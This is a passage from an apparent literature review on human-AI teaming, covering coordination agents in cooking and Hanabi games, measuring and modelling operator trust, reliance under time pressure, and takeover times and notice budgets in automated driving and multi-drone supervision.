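This is low when the network gave a high probability to what then happened. The next state depends partly on what the partner does, so the network can't predict it well unless $z_t$ contains some information about the partner. Training combines the score and the prediction:

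$$\max \; \mathbb{E}_{k \sim K,\; p \sim P_K}\left[ V(\pi, p; k) \right] - \lambda L_{\text{pred}}$$

$P_K$ is the pool from the first stage, and $\lambda$ sets how much the prediction counts.

From $z_t$ alone, a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether an AI partner came from early, midway or late in training, and its accuracy improved as the game went on. The agent also adapted to its partner's skill. In one scene in Coordination Ring, the top pot holds two onions and the right pot, which is closer to the agent, holds one. With a skilled partner, the agent tends to drop its onion in the closer pot and leave the rest to the partner. With an unskilled partner, it tends to fill the top pot so that at least one soup starts cooking. For human partners, the same classifier's estimates only loosely matched their self-reported experience.

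Zhang and colleagues first tested CECP with cloned humans in the five standard kitchens. CECP had the highest average score, even though it had not trained in any of these kitchens and most of the other methods had trained in each one separately.

They then recruited 73 people online and assigned each to either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. After a tutorial, everyone played one game of 200 steps with each of six agents in random order. The agents came from CECP, fictitious co-play, CoMeDi, the many-kitchen method of Jha and colleagues, and two other methods. CECP scored significantly higher than every other method. In surveys after each game, people also rated it as the most adaptive, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way.

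These results are good, and they are more convincing because the clones, the people's scores and the ratings all agree. But CECP wasn't compared with E3T, which had outscored the many-kitchen method with people in the same two kitchens. It is also unclear which part of CECP improved the results. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered scores with AI partners, but nobody tested that version with people. When Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners acted in the same situation, CECP's pool was only about as varied as fictitious co-play's and less varied than CoMeDi's.

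### Searching for the partners an agent handles badly

A fixed pool of partners spends much of the training on partners the agent can already handle. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, train a second program, the adversary, to look for difficult ones. If the adversary earned its reward simply for low team scores, it would choose hopeless partners. When the researchers tried this, one of the partners it found just stood in a corner. Their method, GOAT, rewards the adversary for regret:

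$$R(p, \pi) = V(p, p; k) - V(p, \pi; k)$$

An adversary looks for partners with high regret, and the agent learns to reduce that regret. Regret is how much better a partner scores with a copy of itself than with the agent. A partner that stands in a corner scores nothing with either, so its regret is zero and the adversary gets no reward for choosing it.

The partners come from a generative network trained to imitate a large set of games between cooperative agents. The network stays fixed during the search, so the adversary can pick any style of play the network can produce but can't train it to sabotage the game.

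Forty people played with GOAT and five other kinds of agent. In Counter Circuit, GOAT's scores did not differ significantly from those of the previous best method. In a harder kitchen, where the cooks can choose between onions and tomatoes, GOAT scored 38 percent higher. People found GOAT about as frustrating as the other agents.

However, the p-values in this study look too small. One is about $10^{-180}$, which is hard to get from 40 people playing a single round with each agent. The test probably treated many measurements from the same round as independent, so the 38 percent gain is less certain than the p-values suggest.

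Nobody has compared GOAT with CECP directly, although both studies used Counter Circuit. For someone choosing between them, the most important difference may be that only GOAT trained in the kitchens where it was tested. GOAT suits drones that will only defend one airport, because they can train on that airport's map. CECP looks like the better starting point if the drones have to work at sites they have never seen.

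### When people dislike a partner that scores well

In most of these studies, the agents with the best scores also got the best ratings. The Hanabi study by Siu and colleagues is the best-known exception. Hanabi players see their partner's cards but not their own, and can give only limited hints about what they see, so each player has to work out why the other gave a particular hint. Twenty-nine people played three games with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, and three with Other-Play, a learned agent whose training was meant to prevent private conventions. The researchers varied the order and didn't tell participants which agent was which.

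Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play were not significantly different, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. One participant scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but still stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Experienced players were especially critical of Other-Play. Mental workload was the only question on which neither agent was clearly better. Some people, including one who said "At this point, I don't know what the point is," found Other-Play easy to work with only after they had given up on it, so a low workload rating could be a bad sign.

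The study compared only one agent of each kind, so it can't show that people dislike learned agents in general. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) looked for measurable properties that make a Hanabi agent a better or worse teammate. The researchers first measured agents without human players, on task performance among other things, then checked how closely those measurements matched the preferences of 241 people.

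When a team's score and people's preferences disagree, a designer should consider that the score includes the work the person does to make up for the agent. If someone learns to step aside for an agent that does not give way, the score rises but the agent is no better. That extra work takes attention, which is scarce when an operator is supervising five drones.

But preference can mislead too, because people may simply like a partner that gives way. Jha and colleagues suggest that their agents may have scored lower than E3T partly because they adapted to people even when those people had a poor plan. In an airport, a drone that always fits in with the operator would be pleasant to work with, but it would also go along with the operator's mistakes.

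Handover probably depends most on whether the person can tell what the agent is about to do. In the Hanabi result, people said they understood Other-Play less well, which is worrying. Neither a score nor a preference directly measures this ability to predict the agent, but a researcher could pause some practice games and ask people what the agent will do next.

### What the games leave out

Nobody hands over control in any of these games. Each player controls one cook or one hand of cards from start to finish, and a person with a bad partner can only work around it. The results therefore measure how well an agent works beside a stranger, but not whether that stranger could take over from it in time.

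The games are also short. At the speed Strouse and colleagues used, a 200-step game lasts 40 seconds, far too short to show the loss of attention that worried Bainbridge. People also have little time to learn an agent's conventions, whereas a real operator might work with the same agents for months. Some of the stubborn agents might look better after a week of practice. The worst possible outcome is a lost soup, so people risk little by experimenting with a partner they don't trust.

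Most of the games also have only two players. *Who/What is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021) studied teams of three that sent police, fire and hazardous-materials crews to emergencies in a simulated city. In some teams, one person worked with two AI agents. Mixed teams outscored all-human teams, and all-AI teams did best. Yet people in mixed teams rated their team's shared understanding 58 percent lower than people in all-human teams did. The agents couldn't use the chat window, which may explain much of the gap. The study also had only ten teams of each kind. Here too, each player kept the same vehicles throughout.

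Training with varied partners may not prepare an agent for an override, which changes its partner partway through a task. In fictitious co-play, the agent keeps the same partner for a whole game. Designers could prepare agents for overrides by switching partners during training games. The human corrections that Islam and colleagues used to train the airport drones already contain such switches.

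## Measuring trust while the task is running

Trust is an attitude, so nobody can observe it directly. Most early studies asked people about it once, at the end of the experiment. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, call this the "snapshot" view and point out that two people can report the same trust after very different histories. One operator may have started out sceptical and come to trust the drones, while another trusted them from the start and has just watched one fail. To predict when operators will step in, researchers have to track trust as it changes.

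Researchers can ask the operator, watch what the operator does, or record signals from the body. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, review methods of all three kinds. The main ones compare as follows:

| Measure | What it captures | Interruption | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Several sides of the attitude, such as the agent's perceived ability | High, because the task has to stop | People answer from memory |
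| Single-question rating | Overall trust at that moment | Low if rare, high if frequent | One number doesn't show which agent or event it refers to |
| Reliance | Whether the operator leaves the agent in control or accepts its proposal | None | It rises when the operator is busy |
| Compliance | Whether the operator acts on the agent's alarms and requests | None | People also comply when they have no time to check |
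| Checking | How often the operator verifies the agent's work | None | It falls when other tasks need attention |
| Overrides | When the operator decided to step in | None | A lack of overrides may mean that the operator noticed nothing |
| Gaze | What the operator looks at | Low once the tracker is set up | A long look can mean suspicion, interest or confusion |
| Heart rate and skin conductance | Stress and arousal | Low once the sensors are on | A deadline causes stress too |

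### Asking the operator

*From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* lists the Trust in Automation scale and a trust scale for human-robot interaction, TPS-HRI, among the most widely used questionnaires. The short version of TPS-HRI has 14 questions, which take 70 seconds to answer at five seconds each. An intruder flying straight at the airport can reach it in only about 100 seconds, so operators have to answer a questionnaire like this during a pause or at the end of the run.

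A single question is much quicker. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people in a driving simulator and asked "How much do you trust the system at the moment?" eight times in each 15-minute drive. Drivers heard the question over an intercom and answered aloud with a number from 1 to 7, so they didn't need their eyes or hands to reply.

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, had 51 participants supervise a simulated robot swarm and report only whether their trust had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Each change counted for 5 percentage points, and the simulation paused if 45 seconds passed without a report. At the airport, an operator who forgot to report would face two of these pauses in a single intrusion.

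A study's results can depend on when participants are asked about their trust. Two earlier studies disagreed about whether an early or a late failure damages trust more. The study that found late failures more damaging asked only at the end, when a late failure was still fresh in people's minds. The study that found early failures more damaging added up ratings from the whole session. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this total included the low ratings people gave while recovering from an early failure, but the session ended too soon to collect as many after a late one. When they compared early and late failures themselves, the timing made no difference.

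### Watching what the operator does

Behavioural measures come directly from the log. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes them as the practical choice outside the laboratory, because questions are too intrusive and bodily measures usually need special hardware. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* adds a less obvious behavioural measure, the speed at which people respond to a second task. People who trust the automation tend to respond faster, presumably because they spend less time watching it.

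*Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* warns that different attitudes can produce the same behaviour. Observing whether operators check the agent's work may help to tell these attitudes apart, since an operator who accepts a drone's course because it looks sound has probably glanced at the map first. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) suggests that robots could estimate trust by noticing when people double-check the robots' work.

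In the driving study, trust ratings and behaviour changed together when the risk increased. The first drive was sunny and uneventful. The second had heavy rain, poor visibility, slight swerves towards the lane marking and a threat to the driver's pay. On the second drive, drivers reported lower trust, watched the road more and took manual control more often. However, everyone did the drives in that order, and the automation caused the swerves. The drivers may have been reacting to worse automation as much as to greater danger.

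### Recording bodily signals

Heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, is usually higher when a person is relaxed. Skin conductance rises with sweating. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) treats high variability and low conductance as signs of comfort, which tends to go with trust, but says they don't measure trust directly. This is a serious problem in urgent work because an operator with ten seconds left is tense however well the drones are flying. A researcher would have to compare moments with the same time pressure.

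The signals' one advantage is that they may appear before the operator acts. *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) used face images and skin response to predict trust before each decision. Predictions were more accurate with data from six to three seconds before the decision than with data from the last three seconds. A warning three seconds ahead would be useful, since an intruder covers 30 metres in that time. But if the operator has to decide within four seconds of a problem appearing, most of that earlier period falls before the problem appears.

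Eye tracking still seems the most useful of these methods for studying handover, but *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* concludes that no single signal is fully reliable.

### Why stated trust and reliance come apart

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave people an automated aid for identifying colours. For one group, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 percent during the task, and for the other it fell from 100 to 50. People's use of the aid followed its reliability, but the two groups' trust ratings did not differ. Other studies have found similar mismatches between trust and use. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes one such study of a conversational bot, in which the researchers called the mismatch the "trust reliance paradox".

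The paradox is easier to understand if a trust rating describes only the agent, while the decision to rely on it depends on how it compares with the alternatives. Suppose an operator thinks that a drone picks a good course 70 percent of the time. With a minute to study the map, the operator would find a good course 85 percent of the time, so it makes sense to step in. If there are only five seconds, the operator's success rate drops to 50 percent and it makes sense to leave the drone alone. The operator now relies on the drone more, but still thinks it is right 70 percent of the time. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* also lists workload, risk and the environment as strong influences on whether people use automation.

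Experiments confirm that people rely more on AI under time pressure. In a pathology experiment with 28 participants, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far people moved from their own first estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (ignored the advice) to 1 (adopted it completely). The average rose modestly, from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). The general effect is well enough established that *Offloading Score* (2026) used it to test a new measure of reliance on AI. The study gave 20 people one hour for a coding task and another 20 people four hours, reasoning that a valid measure should be higher for the first group.

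Trust itself may also rise when people are busy. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* cites evidence that people trust automation more as a task gets harder. Some of the extra reliance under pressure could therefore reflect greater trust, and researchers can separate trust from reliance only if they collect trust ratings and record behaviour during the same few minutes.

### Relying on the agent at the right moments

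Relying more on an agent is good when the agent is right and bad when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore asks whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. An agent makes 40 proposals, of which 30 are right and 10 are wrong, and an operator decides whether to accept each one:

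| | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts when the agent is right | 27 of 30 (90%) | 29 of 30 (96.7%) |
| Accepts when the agent is wrong | 6 of 10 (60%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Accepts overall | 33 of 40 (82.5%) | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 1.03 | 0.55 |

The last row comes from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from a general tendency to say yes. Let $H$ be the share of right proposals that the operator accepts and $F$ the share of wrong ones. The sensitivity, called d-prime, is

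$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function $z$ converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of the normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 90 percent becomes 1.28. An operator who accepts right and wrong proposals equally often has a $d'$ of 0. The unhurried operator has a $d'$ of $1.28 - 0.25 = 1.03$, and the hurried operator has a $d'$ of $1.83 - 1.28 = 0.55$.

When hurried, the operator loses almost half of the ability to tell good proposals from bad ones, which is the ability that makes human supervision worth having. A count of good decisions barely shows this loss, because the operator accepts a right proposal or rejects a wrong one 31 times without hurry and 30 times with it. Someone who looked only at reliance might conclude that the hurried operator trusts the agent more.

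However, $d'$ is imprecise when it is estimated from only ten wrong proposals. If the hurried operator had rejected one more of them, $d'$ would have been 0.99, nearly the same as without hurry. A real study needs many more failures, which is another reason to plant them. Researchers also need to know whether the agent was right when the operator overrode it, which they could find out by replaying those cases from a saved state without the override.

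Taking longer over a decision doesn't always help. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer were less likely to follow incorrect AI advice, but also more likely to reject correct advice. This looks more like general caution than better judgement. However, it is only a correlation, and people may take longer over cases where they already doubt the AI.

### Measuring calibration by lost reward

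Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, measure poor trust calibration as the total reward a team would have earned by making the best decision every time, minus the reward it did earn. If a team could have scored 100 points and scored 80, its miscalibration is 20.

To reduce this loss, they use a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from rewards which choice works best in which circumstances. It works in three steps:

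1. The algorithm receives the facts of the case together with the opinions of the person and the AI.
2. It estimates the best answer.
3. It marks each opinion that agrees with its estimate as one to trust, and each opinion that differs as one to distrust.

Henrique and Santos ran the algorithm on records from three earlier studies, in which people predicted the outcome of speed dates, judged whether defendants would break the terms of their release, and diagnosed bowel lesions. They report 10 to 38 percent more reward. Nobody used the method live, so it is unknown whether operators would follow its advice.

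The gains may also owe less to trust than they appear to. In the defendant records, the best version of the algorithm earned the same total in all 100 random orderings of the data, as it would if it always gave the same answer. The scoring rule rewards such behaviour, since a person who estimates a 30 percent risk earns 58 points on average by answering 30 but 70 by answering 0. In the medical records, 8,619 diagnoses covered only 504 videos, so the algorithm may partly have learned the answers for lesions it had already seen.

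The method also requires the result of every decision immediately. The airport operator learns within a minute or two whether a drone caught the intruder, but that result depends on many decisions by five drones.

### Estimating trust between reports

A model can estimate trust between questions, or after the questions have stopped. It treats trust as a hidden state, a quantity that nobody observes but that changes after events that people can observe. In Guo and Yang's model, the estimate after the agent's task number $i$ is

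$$\hat{t}_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_i + \beta_i}, \qquad (\alpha_i, \beta_i) = \begin{cases} (\alpha_{i-1} + w^s,\; \beta_{i-1}) & \text{after a success} \\ (\alpha_{i-1},\; \beta_{i-1} + w^f) & \text{after a failure} \end{cases}$$

Trust runs from 0 to 1. The number $\alpha$ stands for the weight of the person's good experience with the agent and $\beta$ for the weight of the bad. Each success adds $w^s$ to the first and each failure adds $w^f$ to the second. (Formally, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ define a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the range from 0 to 1, and $\hat{t}_i$ is its mean.)

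In one of their examples, Guo and Yang set the success weight $w^s$ to 20 and the failure weight $w^f$ to 50. Suppose an operator starts with $\alpha = 100$ and $\beta = 50$, so trust is 0.67. A success raises it to 0.71, but a failure lowers it to 0.50, and the agent then needs five successes in a row to restore it to 0.67. With these weights, trust in an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time eventually settles at 0.78, so the operator remains more wary than the agent's record justifies.

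Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who each steered four simulated drones with a joystick and looked for threats in the drones' images. The drones raised alerts that were sometimes wrong, and people rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model learned each person's starting values and weights from that person's ratings, supplemented by the other 38 people's data. Its typical error was 0.072, or about 7 points on a scale of 100. Most people's trust followed the model's pattern, but Guo and Yang also identified "oscillators", whose trust swung up and down, and "disbelievers".

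The equation has no term for an override. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) includes one in its model of trust in a table-clearing robot. The model multiplies the current level of trust by one number and adds another, and both numbers depend on whether the robot succeeded, the robot failed or the person intervened. Overrides need their own numbers because a person who intervenes never learns whether the robot would have succeeded. In that study, too, a failure reduced trust more when the person had trusted the robot more beforehand.

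The model by Williams and colleagues lets trust respond differently to good and bad performance. In their study, people set the width of a formation of robots searching for 30 survivors. A wide formation covers ground faster but is more likely to miss someone. The model compares the recent rate of finding survivors with the rate so far, and uses one set of coefficients when the recent rate is higher and another when it is lower.

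They then sorted people into three groups. About 59 percent were "ambivalent", with fairly even reactions. About 33 percent were "pessimistic", quick to lose trust and slow to regain it, and 8 percent were "optimistic", slow to lose trust and quick to regain it. In a second session, the worst errors were smaller with a model for each group than with one for everybody. For the pessimists and optimists, the group models also did better than models fitted to each individual, probably because one short session contains too little data to fit a person well.

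A new operator would therefore only need to be matched to the right group, which should take fewer questions. But the optimistic group had only about four members. The pessimists' coefficients are also strange, because they make predicted trust fall when performance improves. These people may have been reacting to something other than the rate of finding survivors.

Each of these models has to specify whose performance affects trust. Guo and Yang use one trust value for a team of four drones, which is too coarse for an operator who has to decide which drone to redirect. *TIP* (2023) models teams with several people and several robots. It updates a person's trust in a robot after direct experience with it and after a teammate reports how much they trust it, assuming that teammates report truthfully. *Towards Computational Models for Reinforcement Learning in Human-AI teams*, by Frattolillo,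 Brandizzi and colleagues, proposes inputs for a trust function in multi-agent reinforcement learning, including the other agent's action, the reward and any messages, but presents no data.

*Synthesized Trust Learning from Limited Human Feedback for Human-Load-Reduced Multi-Robot Deployments* (Pang, Huang and Liu, 2021) estimates trust from the way a team of six drones flies. Ten volunteers watched simulated flights in which the drones searched a city for victims. They rated their trust in single flights on a scale and said which of two flights they preferred. A neural network then learned to predict these answers from the drones' speed, formation and changes of direction.

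The network predicted the rating correctly 75 percent of the time and the preference 92.5 percent of the time. Without the preference data, its accuracy fell to 70 and 87.5 percent, but it was also trained on 60 examples instead of 100, so the comparison favours the version with preference data. In a fairer test with 60 examples each, choosing flights for which the network's predictions were uncertain raised its accuracy on ratings by 5 points, to 80 percent. Pang and colleagues want drones to use such estimates to ask for help only in critical situations. However, their volunteers only watched, with no option to take control and nothing at stake, so their answers may reflect how good a flight looked more than whether they would depend on it.

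### Whether people update their beliefs as they should

If $w^s$ and $w^f$ both equal 1, Guo and Yang's update is the standard Bayesian estimate of how often the agent succeeds. Bayesian reasoning is the mathematically correct way to revise a belief given new evidence, so real people's trust can be compared with this estimate as a benchmark.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared 240 people with this benchmark over 7,200 trials. Each person worked with the same simulated AI on ten grammar questions, ten travel plans and ten questions about pictures. The order of the tasks varied. The AI was scripted to be right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel and 90 percent on pictures. In each trial, people either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely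 the AI was to be right next time.

How far a belief should move depends on how firm it was. Suppose someone believes the AI is right 60 percent of the time, as firmly as if they had seen nine earlier trials. After one wrong answer, their estimate should fall by $0.6 / 10$, or 6 percentage points. To find out how firm people's beliefs were, Biswas and colleagues asked them beforehand what they would think after one right answer and after one wrong one.

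People revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have (0.52 of the Bayesian step). In the example, the belief would fall by about 3 points instead of 6. The true shortfall may be smaller, because the benchmark depends on people's answers to hypothetical questions, and random errors in those answers would also push the figure below 1. The main analysis kept only 3,430 updates because many answers failed quality checks, but more lenient rules gave similar results.

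Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. People whose final estimate in one task was 10 points higher started the next task with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as irrational. That seems too strict, because the AI was the same and people had no way of knowing that its skill at grammar was unrelated to its skill with pictures. An operator who trusts a drone team more at night because it did well by day is making the same kind of guess, which may well be wrong.

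The study's model implies that a 10-point rise in a person's estimate of the AI's accuracy increased the odds of handing over the question by about 21 percent, while a 10-point rise in self-confidence reduced them by about 14 percent. If operators update these estimates just as slowly in urgent work, they will rely for too long on an agent whose performance suddenly drops, such as a drone team facing a second intruder.

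### What happens to trust after a failure

In the third drive of the driving study, the car swerved strongly into the next lane, either early or late in the drive. Trust dropped at once, then recovered fully over time. Drivers watched the road more as soon as the failure began and less as soon as it ended, when their trust was still low. A system that estimated trust from how much drivers watched the road would have missed most of the recovery.

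Guo and Yang's model predicts that a late failure should harm trust less, because the person has more experience to weigh against it. Ebinger and colleagues expected the same because drivers would understand the system better by then, but they found no such difference. With about 20 drivers in each group and drives of only 15 minutes, their study could have missed a small difference.

With several agents, people also have to work out which one failed. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied 26 people who commanded five aircraft in a naval game. One learned agent advised them on defence and another on attack. Players had 30 seconds for each decision and saw its consequences only later in the game, which lasted up to seven minutes.

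Scores depended mainly on the timing of the defence, and players did best when they sent out defenders late and gradually. But after a bad game, many players delayed their attack and left their defence unchanged. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions and the wrong adviser. They inferred this from the players' moves, however, and players may have delayed their attack simply out of caution. Even so, trust models that lower trust in whichever agent failed could be wrong, because the operator may be blaming another one.

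Researchers have mostly tried to repair trust with words, such as promises and explanations. *Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested whether it helps if the agent also gives up some authority. Thirty people each led a simulated rescue with two robots, which followed written rules. One robot searched on its own, and the person controlled the other. After about four minutes, the first robot broke the agreement and called the second one over without asking.

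The robot then promised 15 of the participants that it would do better. It made the other 15 the same promise but also began to recommend actions instead of announcing them, and gave the person a button to stop it from calling the second robot. Participants rated their trust three times, on a scale that Kroon reports out of 100:

| Average trust | Promise only | Promise and reduced autonomy |
|---|---|---|
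| Before the violation | 66.3 | 63.8 |
| Just after it | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| At the end | 58.8 | 55.1 |

Trust kept falling in both groups after the attempted repair. It fell further in the group whose robot had given up authority, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). Kroon suggests that the button may have kept reminding people of the violation. Six of the 15 people who had the button never pressed it.

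The study can't show that repair is useless, because every participant received a promise and there was no comparison group without one. The violation also lowered trust by only 2 points in one group and 6 in the other, which left little to repair. The simulation slowed from about a tenth of a second per step to more than a second, and several people complained about slow robots. The last rating came at the end of the mission, so it includes that frustration. A better test would add a group that gets no repair and have participants answer a single question soon after the repair, before other problems can affect the answer.

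## How long a person needs to take over, and how to hand over

An operator who rightly doubts a drone still needs time to act. Islam and colleagues did not measure that time in their airport simulation. The best evidence comes from studies of self-driving cars that alert the driver to take over when they meet a situation they can't handle.

### From the call to steady control

A takeover has six steps. The operator notices the request to take over, looks at the scene, understands it, decides what to do, acts, and brings the vehicle back under steady control. Most studies time only the first five steps, ending when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button, and by that measure people are fast. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds.

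People can take control before they look at the road. In the simulator study *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers' Takeover*, between 17.9 and 25.6 percent of drivers who had no advance notice pressed the takeover key before their eyes returned to the road, so for a moment neither the car nor the driver was monitoring traffic.

*Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022) recorded where 30 Volvo employees looked on a public road in Gothenburg. The car seemed to drive itself, but a person in the back seat was secretly steering. When the car asked the driver to take over, a tone sounded and a message appeared on the instrument panel. The driver then had six seconds to take control by pressing two buttons on the steering wheel. At the moment of the request, 37 percent of drivers'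 gaze was on the road. One second later it was 8 percent, because the message had drawn their eyes to the panel. Gaze returned to the level of ordinary driving only about 15 seconds after the request, when the drivers had already been in control for at least nine seconds.

A person can need many seconds to understand a scene after first looking at it. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, a paper on people who take over cars remotely, cites an experiment in which participants watched video clips of a three-lane road and then reproduced the positions of the other cars. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this well, and 20 seconds or more to judge the other cars' relative speeds. An operator who turns to a drone from another task is in a similar position, and 20 seconds is a fifth of the time an intruder needs to reach the airport.

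Drivers regain steady control only some seconds after they take over. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) combined data from two simulator experiments in which drivers had five seconds' notice. Steering settled about 8 seconds after the takeover and speed after 8 to 10. Heart rate took more than 10 seconds to settle, and skin conductance had still not settled when the measurements ended. In earlier studies that the paper cites, drivers said "stable" aloud once they felt fully in control, which took 11.5 to 28.7 seconds on average. A driver who takes 2.72 seconds to act and another 8 to steer steadily needs nearly 11 seconds in total, about twice the notice these drivers had.

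On real roads, the danger often peaks after the person has taken control. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, using systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 percent of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average low point came about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

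The handover may not have caused this, since a closing gap keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect. But a collision-avoidance system that shuts down as soon as the driver touches the controls would do so shortly before the most dangerous moment.

### What makes people faster or slower

Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments, which gives the clearest view of causes:

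| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic around | 0.49 s slower |
| Visual task with the hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| Driver can anticipate the call | 0.54 s faster |
| A call, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
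| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster |

(The rows on closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration each rest on five or fewer studies.)

Drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds to take over in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by separating what drivers can do from what they are motivated to do. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust their seat before they take the wheel. A slow takeover can therefore be a careful one. In some experiments, people under pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

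Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-urgent takeovers. Twenty-six people in a simulator either monitored the automation or read a newspaper until the car signalled them to take over. The simulated car was travelling at 70 miles per hour, according to *Over to You, Automation* (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, 2017). Takeover times ran from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, and those reading were slower and varied more. Allowing only the average takeover time would leave many of these people without enough time.

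Side tasks seem to delay a takeover most when they occupy the hands. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers took longer to move their arms back to the wheel than to perceive and process the request to take over. In a control room, an operator holding a telephone may lose more time than one reading a second screen.

The newer *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, also finds that warnings shorten takeover time, with reductions of 64.7 percent for alerts and 14.8 percent for head-up displays. But it finds that takeovers get 10.8 percent faster with each step up in traffic, while Zhang and colleagues found them slower in traffic. Both results could be right in different situations, because other cars give the driver more to look at and also more reason to hurry.

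All these averages leave out people who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results can't show how much notice would be safe, because accidents depend on the slowest responses.

### How much notice to give

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and propose to set the time budget separately for each takeover:

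$$\text{time budget} = \text{predicted takeover time} + \text{buffer}$$

The buffer gives the driver time to carry out the manoeuvre and allows for errors in the prediction. Liang and colleagues calculated it by subtracting measured takeover times from the time budgets that earlier studies had recommended. Takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, so most of the notice was for what happens after the driver first touches the controls.

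The total of 8.65 seconds is a weak guide, though, because longer time budgets might have done better. Eight of the eleven studies in the comparison recommended either the longest budget they had tested or a longer one. One study, for example, tested 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds and recommended 15.

Liang and colleagues also think notice can be too long, because drivers may mistake an early alert for a false alarm and ignore it. The evidence for this seems weaker, since the study they cite, by Huang and Pitts, tested only four and seven seconds. Researchers in another study tested notice of up to 60 seconds and considered 10 acceptable, and in a third, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. In a power-grid control room, where notice can exceed half an hour, interruptions are more of a concern than reaction speed.

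A system can warn only of trouble it detects. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in which the takeover warning came about half a second before the car left its lane. Hardly anybody could respond in that time, so the only real protection was a driver who was already watching.

### One operator and several agents

With several agents, a call can arrive while the operator is still dealing with the last one. Suppose each agent gives 15 seconds' notice. The operator needs 6 seconds to reorient, which is quick compared with the video experiment, and then 20 seconds to fix the problem. The second agent calls 5 seconds after the first:

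| Second | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calls | |
| 5 | | Calls |
| 6 | Operator starts to fix the problem | |
| 15 | Deadline, already met | |
| 20 | | Deadline passes |
| 26 | Problem fixed | Operator starts to reorient |
| 32 | | Earliest possible action |

The operator makes no mistakes but still misses the second call by 12 seconds. Each agent gives more than twice as much notice as a person needs to reorient, so testing one agent at a time would not have revealed the problem.

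Let $N$ be the notice, $r$ the time to reorient, $f$ the time to fix the problem and $g$ the gap between the two calls. The operator finishes with the first agent at $r + f$ and can act on the second at $2r + f$. The second agent's deadline is at $g + N$, so the operator is in time only if

$$g \geq 2r + f - N$$

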